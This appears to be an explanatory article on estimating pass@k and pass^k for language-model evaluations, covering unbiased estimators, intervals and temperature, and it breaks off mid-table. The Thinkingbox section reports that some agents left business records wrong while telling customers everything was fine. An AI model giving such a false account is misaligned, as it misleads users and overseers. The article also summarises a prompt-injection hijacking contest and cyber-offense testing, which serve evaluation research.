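# Pass-at-k capability estimates: how they are computed, how uncertain they are, and how outsiders check them

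## What does a pass-at-k estimate measure, and why do safety evaluations use it?

A pass-at-k (pass@k) estimate is the estimated probability that an AI system succeeds at least once in k attempts at a task. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, on average, has a pass@1 of 10% on that problem and a pass@10 of about 65%. Researchers first used the measure to grade programs written by language models. AI developers and government institutes now use it, or something close to it, to judge whether a model can do dangerous things such as breaking into a computer system, because someone who wants to misuse a model can usually try more than once.

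### Tasks, attempts and the success probability

A task is one problem or scenario that evaluators give the model, such as writing a function that fits a description or getting a secret string out of a protected server. An attempt is one complete run at the task, from the first prompt until the model finishes or exhausts its budget. A scorer, which can be a program, a person or another model, then marks the attempt as a success or a failure. For code, the scorer is usually a set of unit tests, which are small checks that the function returns the right output. For hacking tasks, the scorer often checks whether the model submitted the secret string, which it could get only by breaking into the server.

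Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can fail a task and then solve it on the next attempt with nothing changed. The success probability, p, is the chance that one attempt at a given task succeeds. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, define it for a fixed agent configuration and a fixed grader. A different prompt, a larger budget or a stricter scorer therefore gives a different p for the same model.

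The step from one attempt to k attempts is short. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and in every other case at least one succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.1, the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so pass@10 is about 0.65. Pass@20 is about 0.88, and reaching 0.99 takes 44 attempts.

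The pass-at-k formula depends heavily on attempts being independent. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) treat every attempt as a fresh draw with the same success probability p. They note that this assumption excludes a model that repairs its code after reading the error messages, or an attacker who rewrites the prompt after each refusal. A model or attacker that learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts.

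A benchmark contains many tasks, and its pass@k is the average of the tasks' own values. The order of the two steps matters: first the formula for each task, then the average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, show three programming problems on which Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, had success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Applying the formula to each gives:

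| Problem | pass@1 (p) | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Middling | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Hard | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

Putting the average p of 0.36 into the formula would give a pass@10 of 0.99 instead of 0.63. This calculation treats the three problems as equally hard, but extra tries barely raise the chance of solving the hard one.

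### Where the measure came from

Code was a natural place to start because a computer can easily test a program and discard it if it fails. Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019), in *SPoC*, built a system that turned line-by-line English descriptions into C++ programs. They scored it by its "success rate at B", the share of programs for which it found an accepted version within B trials, where each trial was one call to the compiler and one run on the tests. The rate was 25.6% with only the system's top-ranked translation and 44.7% with a search of 100 trials. The search tried candidates in ranked order, so these trials were not the independent draws that the formula above assumes.

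Chen and colleagues adopted the measure and gave it its present form. They wrote 164 Python problems by hand and drew 200 programs per problem from Codex. They then estimated pass@k for k up to 100 from the number of programs that passed, using a formula that avoids the bias of substituting the observed success rate for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

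They also found that the best setup depends on k. For a smaller version of the model, the best temperature (the setting that controls how random the model's output is) was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts, because variety helps only when there are many attempts. A pass@1 and a pass@100 reported for the same model may therefore come from two different setups, each with its own p for every task.

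### The true value and the estimate of it

Evaluators can't observe p directly, so they run a task n times, count c successes, and estimate p as c/n. If a model's true p on a task is 0.1 and an evaluator runs the task 20 times, the most likely count is two successes. But about 12% of such studies would end with no successes, and about 13% with four or more, even though the model and the task are the same in all of them.

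The standard error measures this variation as the typical distance between an estimate and the average estimate across repetitions of the same study. In this example, it is about 7 percentage points.

An evaluator who has seen 2 successes in 20 attempts can also report a confidence interval, which is a range from a procedure that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. One standard exact procedure gives a range from about 1% to 32% here. The 95% describes how often the procedure captures the true value over many studies, not the probability that this particular range contains p.

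Coverage is the share of studies in which a procedure's range contains the true value, and it can be lower than the stated confidence level. Many introductory courses teach the range "estimate plus or minus about two standard errors", with the standard error calculated from the observed rate. In the 12% of studies with no successes, the standard error is then zero, so the range runs from 0 to 0 and misses the true value of 0.1. Coverage in this example is therefore about 88%. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) warn in *Don't Pass@k* that, on small samples, such intervals can have zero width or extend below 0 or above 1.

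Hariri and colleagues prefer a credible interval. The evaluator begins with a prior, which describes how plausible each value of p was before the test, then updates it with the data and reports a range that contains p with 95% probability. If the evaluator initially treats all values of p as equally plausible, 2 successes in 20 attempts give a range from about 3% to 30%. Most readers wrongly interpret a confidence interval the same way, as a range that contains p with 95% probability. A different prior gives a different credible interval, and with 20 attempts the difference can be noticeable.

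For a whole benchmark, evaluators also have to decide whether to estimate the model's average on those particular tasks or its average over the wider class of tasks from which the benchmark is a sample. Milletarì and Kundu point out that uncertainty about the wider class remains even if p is known perfectly for every task in the benchmark. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the government, makes the same distinction between "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy" and reports wider intervals for generalized accuracy.

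### Why one success counts

At-least-one-success measures suit safety work because an attacker can often try again and needs to get in only once. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for offensive cyber skills, gives the example of a model that succeeds in 1% of runs at $1 a run. An attacker using it would spend about $100 on average to break in, even though a 1% success rate makes the model look incapable of the task.

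The company's own test results are similar. On a challenge about a misused encryption scheme, one model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 a run, or about $224 per success. At that rate, 100 attempts would cost $381 and, by the formula, have about an 82% chance of at least one success.

This reasoning holds only if two things are true of the attacker. The first is that they can easily try again. Irregular notes that a failed cyberattack can leave the target unchanged and the way in still open, but it also describes operations in which one failure alerts the defenders or permanently closes the way in. For those operations, success within very few attempts matters more.

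The attacker must also be able to recognise a success. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of the best of k samples when an oracle that knows the tests picks it. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. With 100 samples per problem, at least one program was correct for 77.5% of the problems. When the researchers picked one of the 100 without running the tests, choosing the program to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, the share fell to 44.5%. Most of the gain from repeated attempts therefore depended on being able to check the answers. An intruder usually can, because a working exploit opens the server. Someone who collects ten conflicting pieces of laboratory advice may have no quick way to tell which is right, so pass@10 probably overstates how much the model helps them.

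Even without considering attackers, one genuine success shows that the model has the capability, however rarely it appears, whereas repeated failures show only that this setup did not bring it out. Irregular therefore treats the step from no successes to any success as a likely capability threshold, and wants evaluators to report how much they spent before giving up on an unsolved task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's current flagship model, treats evaluation results as a lower bound on capability because better prompting, more training or longer runs could bring out more. This reasoning depends on accurate scoring, since one failed attempt wrongly marked as a success moves a task from unsolved to solved.

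Safety evaluations also use pass-at-k because models have so many users. Kazdan and colleagues note that developers serve hundreds of millions of people a day, and at that scale events that are rare in any single attempt can happen often. If a harmful request has a one-in-a-million chance of getting through a model's safeguards on each attempt, the probability that it gets through at least once in a million independent attempts is about 0.63.

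In one of its tests of Astra's safeguards, OpenAI counts the model as successful for a budget of n attacks only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all n. The probability of success is therefore one minus the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once. This is an instance of pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, which is the natural measure when people need a system to work every time.

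### Current examples

The Astra system card gives a simple example of pass@k in its results for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. To solve a task, the model must meet all six of its objectives. OpenAI ran four independent attempts per task and reports pass@4, so n and k are both 4 and a task passes if any attempt does. Astra solved 260 of the 262 tasks (99.2%), while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 180 (68.7%).

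Evaluators choose what counts as a task. DAPLab, a group at Columbia University, presents the same benchmark as 1,572 graded tasks, six for each of the 262 programs. In its own comparison of five models, the strongest model scored 61.4% per program with credit for partial solutions, and fully solved 31.5%.

noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch, gives single-attempt success rates of 88.0% for Astra and 55.9% for Sol. If Sol had a 55.9% chance on every task, it would have solved about 96% of them within four attempts. Its pass@4 was only 68.7%, so its failures must be concentrated in programs that it almost never solves, and retrying helps it much less than its average success rate suggests.

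Outside evaluators also report success in this form. Irregular tested Astra on ten long attack scenarios, and its report *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* says the model succeeded at least once on nine of them, with an average success rate of 59%. The first result would be easier to interpret alongside the number of attempts per scenario, because more attempts can raise this count but never lower it.

CAISI, a government body, worked with the UK AI Security Institute, the security firm Gray Swan and several AI developers to analyse a public contest in which participants tried to hijack AI agents by making them follow an attacker's instructions. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models, an average of roughly 19,000 per model. CAISI reports a key finding in terms of at least one successful attack, which is the same criterion as pass@k at a very large k. The pass@k formula does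 not apply, however, because contestants could change their attacks as they learned what worked, so the attempts did not share a single success probability p.

A reader should also look for the number of tasks, as CAISI's assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 shows. CAISI based the model's overall cyber score on one benchmark, ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks require a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also used ExploitBench for Astra, with five attempts per task and full credit if any of the five took complete control of the target program. CAISI gives a 95% confidence interval for Kimi K3's score and explains that it is wider than the other models' intervals because their scores draw on more tasks from more areas of cyber capability.

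## How is pass-at-k computed from a limited number of attempts?

An evaluator who has run a task n times and counted c successes still has to turn those two numbers into an estimate of pass@k. The usual formula comes from Chen and colleagues:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The formula gives the share of all sets of k attempts that contain at least one success.

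### Counting the sets

Suppose a model succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts and the evaluator wants pass@5. There are C(20, 5) = 15,504 ways to pick 5 of the 20 attempts, and C(18, 5) = 8,568 of them include only the 18 failures. The other 6,936 include at least one success, so the estimate is 6,936/15,504, or 0.447. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the ratio in the formula, here 8,568/15,504, as the probability that a random set of k attempts misses every success.

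An estimator is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the study equals the true value. This estimator is unbiased because of how it scores each set of five attempts. Any five attempts, chosen before anyone looks at the results, all fail with probability (1 − p)^5. If a set scores 1 when it contains a success and 0 when it doesn't, its expected score is 1 − (1 − p)^5, which is pass@5. The estimate is the mean of 15,504 such scores, one for each possible set of five. Its expected value is also pass@5, even though the sets overlap heavily, because the mean of quantities with the same expected value has that expected value whether or not they are independent.

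Chen and colleagues prove the same thing by adding up over every possible count of successes. The step that makes the sum work is the identity C(n, c) × C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = C(n − k, c), which gives:

average of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = (1 − p)^k × Σ C(n − k, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n − k − c) = (1 − p)^k

The sum runs over every possible number of successes in n − k attempts, so it equals 1.

The proof assumes that the evaluator fixed n in advance. Someone who runs a task until the model succeeds and then stops will record one success in however many attempts it took. On a task with p = 0.1, the success rate recorded this way averages about 0.26.

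The formula also needs n to be at least k, because four attempts contain no set of five. If k is larger than n, no estimate based on c can have an average equal to pass@k for every p, because for a fixed n that average is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while pass@k is a polynomial of degree k. Estimates for k above n therefore need extra assumptions about p, so Kazdan and colleagues mark that range on their graphs as extrapolation.

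### Computing it without huge numbers

For n = 200 and k = 100, C(n, k) has 59 digits, and for larger studies it can exceed what ordinary computer arithmetic can hold. Chen and colleagues therefore cancel the common factors first and multiply small fractions. Abi-Karam and Hao (2025), in *HLS-Eval*, a benchmark for writing code that becomes computer hardware, print a short version of the calculation:

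estimated pass@k = 1 − (1 − k/(n − c + 1)) × (1 − k/(n − c + 2)) × … × (1 − k/n)

The product has one factor for each success. With 2 successes in 20 attempts and k = 5, it is (1 − 5/19) × (1 − 5/20) = 0.553, so the estimate is again 1 − 0.553 = 0.447.

If fewer than k attempts failed, every set of k must include a success, so the code immediately returns 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds logarithms instead of multiplying fractions. That version needs the same check because it would otherwise take the logarithm of zero or a negative number.

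### Why the obvious shortcut comes out too low

The plug-in estimate puts the observed success rate, c/n, straight into the formula for pass@k, giving 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. With 2 successes in 20 attempts and k = 5, it is 1 − 0.9^5 = 0.410, lower than the 0.447 from counting sets.

If p is 0.1, the true pass@5 is also 0.410, so the plug-in is the better of the two estimates when the evaluator sees two successes. The number of successes will vary if the 20-attempt study is repeated, so the table shows what both formulas would give across many repetitions, with p = 0.1 throughout.

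| Successes in 20 attempts | Share of studies | Counting sets | Plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 19% | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 9% | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 5 or more | 4% | 0.81 or more | 0.76 or more |
| Average of all studies | | 0.41 | 0.38 |

The plug-in estimate is too low on average because pass@k rises steeply at first as the success rate per attempt, p, increases, and then flattens out. A success count that is too low by chance therefore lowers the estimate more than a count that is too high by the same amount raises it.

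The plug-in estimate amounts to drawing k attempts from the pool and putting each one back before drawing the next, as Chen and colleagues explain. When 5 attempts are drawn this way from 20, the same attempt comes up more than once about 42% of the time. Drawing a failed attempt again gives the model no new chance to succeed.

*Pdb or Not to Be* (2026), a comparison of tools for debugging programs, estimates the chance that at least one of k different agents solves a task when each agent has one try. Each agent has its own batch of n runs, so the paper multiplies the agents' observed failure rates and subtracts the result from 1. This estimate is unbiased because the batches are independent, and the average of a product of independent numbers is the product of their averages. The ordinary plug-in estimate is biased because it uses one batch's failure rate for all k factors, so the same sampling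 error enters each one.

For a single task, the plug-in's bias is fairly harmless. In the example above, the plug-in's results vary slightly less from study to study than the unbiased estimator's, and they are slightly closer to the truth on a typical measure of error. The bias matters more when results are averaged over many tasks, because random errors partly cancel and the bias doesn't. With 100 tasks like this one, the plug-in's average has a standard error of about 0.02 and still has a bias of 0.03.

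The bias also depends on n, which can distort comparisons between models. For a task with p = 0.1 and a true pass@10 of 0.65, the plug-in estimate averages 0.57 with 20 attempts and 0.64 with 200, so a model can appear to gain seven points just from being tested more. Chen and colleagues found that some bias remains even when n is more than five times k.

Evaluators do use different n for different models. *PythonSaga* (2024) reports that the developers of StarCoder, a code-writing model, made 200 attempts per problem with open-source models and 20 with models available only through a company's interface. At k = 1 both formulas reduce to c/n, so the difference in n adds noise but no bias. At larger k, only the set-counting formula keeps the comparison unbiased.

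The two formulas give closer results as n grows with k held fixed, which makes them easy to confuse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends the set-counting formula and illustrates it with 50 successes in 200 attempts, but the pass@10 it gives, about 0.94, is the result of the plug-in formula, while the set-counting formula gives 0.95.

Pass-at-k has to be estimated only when p is unknown. In one set of image-labelling experiments, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) took p to be the probability that the model gave to the correct label. It computed 1 − (1 − p)^k for each image and averaged the results, which required no sampling and introduced no bias.

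### Running exactly k attempts

A cruder method is to run each task exactly k times and record whether any attempt succeeded. OpenAI used this method for Astra's pass@4 result on SRE-Bench. The method is unbiased because it is the set-counting formula with n = k, where there is only one set to count. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* is therefore wrong to call it biased. Chen and colleagues list it among the unbiased methods and object only that its results vary too much.

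Pass@5 estimates made from exactly five attempts vary because the method records only whether any attempt succeeded. A task with one success and a task with five both count as solved. For a task with a 0.1 chance of success on each attempt, the standard error of pass@5 is about 0.49 with five attempts and 0.23 with 20.

Most of that improvement comes from running more attempts. Splitting the 20 attempts into four groups of five and averaging the four yes-or-no results would give a standard error of about 0.25. Counting all 15,504 sets of five lowers it a little further without more attempts, and *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) gives this reduction as a reason for using the formula.

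A larger batch of n attempts also lets evaluators estimate pass@k for every k up to n. The same 200 attempts can give pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100, whereas the cruder method would need a new study for each. Evaluators can use the same approach for scores with partial credit by taking the best score in each set of k attempts and averaging over all such sets.

### One task at a time

Estimated pass@k, like true pass@k, is calculated for each task and then averaged across tasks. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, one that the model never solves (p = 0) and one that it solves half the time (p = 0.5). Pass@5 is 0 on the first task and 0.97 on the second, so the average is 0.48. Pooling the attempts first gives an overall success rate of 0.25, and putting that into the formula gives 0.76. This is too high, because the model can never solve half of the benchmark, so its true score can't exceed 0.5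 however many attempts it gets.

Milletarì and Kundu point out that the pooled figure measures a different quantity. Here, 0.76 is the probability of at least one success when each of the five attempts is on a freshly drawn task. That could describe an attacker who tries many targets once each, but not one who keeps trying to break into the same server.

Pooling across tasks raises the result unless every task has the same p or k is 1, in which case the result doesn't change. The size of the error depends on how much p varies between tasks, so a reader who has only the overall success rate can't correct for it.

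Attempts at the same task can also come from different sources. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) studies a system that makes the same number of attempts with each of several ideas, or "concepts", for solving a problem. The paper notes that the standard formula isn't exactly unbiased here, because a random set drawn from the whole pool may contain too many attempts from one concept and too few from another.

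The same problem would arise if an evaluator pooled attempts made with different prompts. Suppose one prompt never works and another works half the time. Someone who tries each prompt once succeeds with probability 0.5, but a large pool with equal numbers of attempts from both gives a pass@2 of about 0.44. The paper's remedy is to estimate the probability that every attempt fails separately for each concept, multiply those probabilities, and subtract the product from 1.

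### How many attempts to run

With the set-counting formula, n limits how large k can be and affects how coarse the estimates are, but it doesn't change their average. One success in n attempts gives an estimate of k/n, so with 20 attempts the estimated pass@5 of a task is either 0 or at least 0.25. With 200 attempts, the smallest estimate above zero is 0.025. This matters for dangerous tasks that a model rarely solves, because with a small n the evaluator can only report zero or a quite large value.

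Recent studies choose n partly by problem difficulty and partly by the computation required. *Guided-RLVR* (2026), which tests a training method, uses 128 attempts per problem on sets of 30 and 83 hard competition mathematics problems, and 16 on two sets of 500 moderate problems. Its reasoning is that hard problems need many attempts to show what a model can solve, while 16 are enough for moderate ones. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) uses 20 attempts per problem for routine checks during training and 128 for full evaluations.

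*Guided-RLVR* reports results up to k = 128, the same as its n. At k = 128, the estimate for each problem is a single yes or no, as in the cruder method. Abi-Karam and Hao have the same difficulty with five attempts per design. Their pass@1 averages five results, but their pass@5 shows only whether any of the five worked. Chen and colleagues avoided this by making 200 attempts and stopping at k = 100.

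When evaluators can run only a few attempts per task, they can also use results from other tasks. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, use the results from the whole benchmark to estimate how success probabilities are distributed across tasks, then combine that distribution with each task's own count of successes. A task with no successes in ten attempts then gets an estimate somewhat above zero if low but non-zero probabilities appear common among the other tasks. The estimate for any one task is no longer unbiased, and its quality depends on how well the assumed distribution fits the benchmark.

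### Temperature

Temperature affects pass@k by changing p, the probability that a single attempt solves the task. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely next word, so in principle every attempt is identical. Each task then has a p of 0 or 1, and pass@100 equals pass@1. A higher temperature makes the model less reliable on tasks it usually solves, but can let it sometimes solve tasks it would otherwise always fail.

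Suppose a benchmark has one easy task and one hard task, and the two settings give these success probabilities:

| Setting | p, easy task | p, hard task | Average pass@1 | Average pass@3 | Average pass@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| High temperature | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.96 |

The low temperature is better for one attempt, but the high temperature is better for three or more. This reversal can happen only across a mixture of tasks, because on any single task the temperature with the higher p also has the higher pass@k for every k. With many attempts, the easy tasks are almost certain to be solved at either temperature, so the difference in the average comes mainly from the hard ones. This is why the best temperature for Codex was higher for 100 attempts than for one.

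Many studies use one temperature for every k. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* uses 0.6 for values of k up to 128. This is reasonable because it compares models before and after training under identical conditions. But using one temperature could underestimate a dangerous capability, because someone planning 100 attempts can choose the temperature that works best for 100.

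Trying several temperatures and reporting the best result tends to overstate pass@k, even if each estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate is often one that chance pushed up. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, an open model that they compared with Codex, at three temperatures and reported the best results, 6.4% for pass@1 and 21.3% for pass@100. Evaluators can avoid this bias by using one batch of attempts to choose the temperature and a fresh batch to estimate pass@k.

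Other sampling settings can have similar effects. In *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of an answer in any order. Filling in the most certain words first improves single attempts but makes the attempts more alike, so repeated attempts help less. On Chen and colleagues' Python problems, two ways of measuring certainty gave pass@1 scores of 72.5% and 58.4%, but with repeated attempts the scores were 90.5% and 90.3%.

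Attempts can also be coordinated so that they differ from one another more than independent attempts would. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) does this while keeping each attempt's success probability at p, and proves that pass@k can be at most k × p, or 1 if k × p exceeds 1. For p = 0.1 and k = 5, this maximum is 0.50, while independent attempts give a pass@k of 0.41. Evaluators who test such a system need to run whole coordinated groups of k attempts, because p alone no longer determines pass@k.

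## When is pass-at-k the wrong quantity to report?

Pass@k rises with k on any task that a model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so even a weak model scores well with enough attempts. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, illustrates this with dice in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*. If a 20-sided die passes when it lands on one chosen number, its pass@1 is 5%, its pass@25 is 72% and its pass@100 is 99.4%. Brooker objects that 99.4% looks like an excellent result for something that works one time in 20.

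A large k also hides differences between models. A model that succeeds on half of its attempts has a pass@100 of almost 100%, only 0.6 points higher than a die that succeeds on 5% of its rolls. The problem is worse on tasks that can be solved by luck, since random guessing on a four-option question has a pass@10 of 94%.

Average pass@k on a benchmark can't rise above the share of tasks that the model can solve at all. Brooker's claim that some fairly low k can make anything look good is therefore less true of a whole benchmark than of a single die.

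### The cost of trying again

Pass@k also doesn't measure the resources that the attempts use. Suppose someone stops at the first success and gives up after 100 failures. They will make about 20 attempts on average if each has a 5% chance of success, and about two if each has a 50% chance, but pass@100 is nearly the same in both cases. Milletarì and Kundu point out that retries on long tasks can use a lot of time and computing power. They suggest reporting the number of retries, tool calls and tokens (the units of text a model processes) alongside success rates.

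Failed attempts can also do damage. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on Thinkingbox, a set of 507 simulated business tasks such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. The agent talks to a simulated customer and edits the company's records. The software restores the records before every attempt, so pass@k on this benchmark describes retries from a clean start. A real company whose agent has refunded the wrong customer would have to find and reverse the refund before trying again.

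A real user would also have to notice the mistake. Thinkingbox's scorer compares the final records with a hidden correct version, which a user wouldn't have. Across 14 models, an average of 10% of failures were cases where the agent changed the records but left them in the wrong state, sometimes while telling the customer that everything was fine. For OpenAI's o3-pro, the figure was 28%. A user who saw only the agent's replies would struggle to pick the one good attempt out of 20, just as Chen and colleagues struggled to pick a correct Codex program without running the tests.

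### Ranking models from a few attempts

Hariri and colleagues (ICLR 2026) argue that pass@k gives unstable rankings when there are few attempts. One reason is that it barely distinguishes between models on easy problems. If one model solves a problem 60% of the time and another 80%, both have a pass@8 above 99.9%. The ranking then depends on the few hard problems, where a single lucky success can change the estimate a lot.

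Their alternative is to estimate the success probability per attempt and attach a credible interval. They use a Dirichlet prior, which can handle several grades of answer, such as correct, partly correct and wrong. With only success and failure, their standard version treats every value of p as equally plausible. Updating it with the results has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the task's record. The posterior mean, which is the average value of p after taking the data into account, is therefore:

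posterior mean = (c + 1) / (n + 2)

Two successes in 20 attempts give 3/22, or 0.136, instead of the observed 0.10. The model's score is the average of these values over all M tasks. If m stands for a task's posterior mean, the uncertainty of the score is:

standard deviation = (1/M) × √( Σ m(1 − m) / (n + 3) )

With many tasks, the 95% credible interval is roughly the score plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. It covers the model's average on those particular tasks, not on similar ones.

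To compare two models, Hariri and colleagues calculate z, the difference between their scores divided by √(s₁² + s₂²), where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations. If z is 1.645, there is a 95% probability that the higher-scoring model is really better. They also offer a simpler rule that declares no winner if the two credible intervals overlap. The simpler rule is much stricter. When both models have the same standard deviation, their 95% intervals separate only once z reaches 2.77, which corresponds to a probability of 99.7%.

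Small differences between models take many attempts to confirm. In a simulation with 30 questions, two models had true average success rates of 60.8% and 62.1%. With 80 attempts per question, the better model came out ahead 83.7% of the time. Reaching a z-score of 1.645 took about 199 attempts per question, or nearly 6,000 answers from each model.

The researchers then ran real models on problems from four mathematics contests, with 80 attempts per problem, and used the ranking by average accuracy over all 80 as the reference. They repeatedly resampled the attempts to measure how many each method needed before its ranking of 11 models matched the reference and stayed there. On problems from HMMT, a contest run by Harvard and MIT students, their method needed 44 attempts on average and the best version of pass@k needed about 70. On Brown University's contest, the figures were 27 and about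 49. On the 2025 AIME, an American high-school contest, even their own method didn't reliably settle within 80 attempts. When they ranked 20 models on those AIME problems and treated neighbours with a z below the threshold as tied, only 11 distinct places remained, and five models shared fifth place.

Hariri and colleagues prove that when every task has the same number of attempts, the posterior mean always ranks models in the same order as plain average accuracy. The advantage in these ranking experiments therefore comes from using pass@1 instead of pass@k, not from the prior, though the Bayesian method does add the interval.

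The reference ranking was also a pass@1 ranking, and the true order by pass@8 can be different, just as the best temperature for one attempt can differ from the best for many. In the simulation, all the methods eventually reached the same ranking, so pass@k was slow there because of noise. On the real contests, some of the disagreement could arise because the two orders actually differ. The results are a good reason not to use pass@k to decide which model is more accurate per attempt, but they provide little evidence about which model would do better with eight tries.

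### What the prior adds when successes are rare

The imaginary success that the prior adds matters most when there are few real ones. A task with no successes in 20 attempts gets a posterior mean of 1/22, or 4.5%. With no successes in five attempts the mean would be 14%, and in 80 attempts 1.2%, so a model that never solves the task looks more capable when it is tested less.

Averaging over tasks doesn't remove this effect. Suppose a model can't solve any of 100 tasks and fails all 20 attempts at each. The formulas above give a score of 4.5%, with a 95% credible interval from about 3.7% to 5.4%. The interval excludes the true value of zero because the method adds one imaginary success per task, or 100 in total.

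The effect on pass@k is even larger. With the same prior, no successes in n attempts give an expected pass@k of k/(n + k + 1), so a task with 20 failures has an expected pass@10 of 32%. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, adds half a success and half a failure, and gives 18% for the same task. Li and colleagues use this prior to sort tasks by difficulty before training a model. An estimate above zero is reasonable, because 20 failures can't prove that a dangerous task is impossible. But its size depends mostly on the prior, so evaluators should also report the estimate under a different one.

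A prior based on an older model can push the estimate the other way. Hariri and colleagues simulated this by adding an earlier version's results to the new version's record. A few old attempts per question improved the rankings when there was little new data, but 16 per question eventually made them worse than using no old data. In a safety test, such a prior could hide a new ability. If the old model failed 16 times and the new one succeeds twice in 20 attempts, the posterior mean is 7.9% instead of 13.6%.

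### Requiring every attempt to succeed

Brooker's preferred measure for most agents is pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. People who ask an agent to do something ten times and see it work once will probably conclude that it is broken. For a task with success probability p:

pass^k = p^k

The unbiased estimate from c successes in n attempts counts sets, as the pass@k formula does, but keeps only the sets in which every attempt succeeded:

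estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose an agent completes a task in 12 of 20 attempts. Of the 15,504 possible sets of five attempts, 792 contain only successes, so the estimated pass^5 is 5.1%. Only 56 contain no success, so the estimated pass@5 is 99.6%. The two measures start at the same value and move apart quickly:

| k | Estimated pass@k | Estimated pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
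| 2 | 85% | 35% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 100% | 0.04% |

The plug-in shortcut, (c/n)^k, gives 7.8% for pass^5. On average, this overestimates the chance that all five attempts succeed, because it can count the same success more than once.

A large enough k makes almost any system look bad on pass^k, which is the opposite of the weakness Brooker finds in pass@k. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time has a pass^20 of only 36%. That number is useful if someone needs 20 successes in a row.

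Li and colleagues ran every Thinkingbox task 20 times, so pass@20 is the share of tasks a model completed at least once and pass^20 is the share it completed every time. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, had a pass@20 of 89.4% and a pass^20 of 10.9%, so it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on nearly four-fifths of the tasks. Its pass@1 of 51.7% doesn't show this inconsistency, because a model that always solved half the tasks and never solved the rest would score about the same.

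Pass^20 also separates models that look fairly close on a single attempt. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were about nine points apart on pass@1 (66.5% and 57.4%) but about 30 points apart on pass^20 (47.5% and 17.6%).

### More reliable without solving more tasks

Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3.8-27B on 187 other business tasks, rewarding attempts that passed all the checks. Its pass@1 on the benchmark rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu compared the model before and after this training and found that pass@20 hardly changed. The 95% confidence intervals for the differences in pass@5 and pass@20 both included zero, so the data don't rule out a small change in either direction. The estimates of pass^5 and pass^20 rose.

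Milletarì and Kundu conclude that the training mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve. The training probably had this effect partly because Li and colleagues left out tasks that the model seemed to solve less than 8% of the time, and replaced any group of eight training attempts that all had the same result. The model therefore had little chance to learn from tasks it almost always failed.

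The gain was also uneven. In Milletarì and Kundu's counts, summed across the five business areas, the observed success rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. Some of these changes will be noise, since each rate comes from only 20 attempts.

If training raises the success probability on a task from 20% to 40%, pass@20 rises only from 98.8% to nearly 100%, so someone who looked only at pass@20 could conclude that the training had achieved almost nothing. But the average number of attempts needed for a success falls from five to two and a half. For an attacker who pays for each attempt, halving the cost could matter more than the extra percentage point.

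### Choosing the measure

Brooker calls pass@k "mostly" bunk but makes an exception for simple tasks where results can be checked reliably and no person is waiting for each answer. He doesn't discuss misuse, but an attacker who can keep trying and can tell when a break-in has worked meets most of these conditions. That attacker cares about the chance of at least one success, and failed attempts matter only for the resources they use.

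Pass^k may be the right quantity if the same attacker has a different plan. If a break-in takes five steps and any failure alerts the defenders, a 60% chance of success at each step gives an 8% chance of success overall. Someone relying on an agent to process refunds has a similar problem, since one wrong refund can matter even if the next attempt is correct.

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
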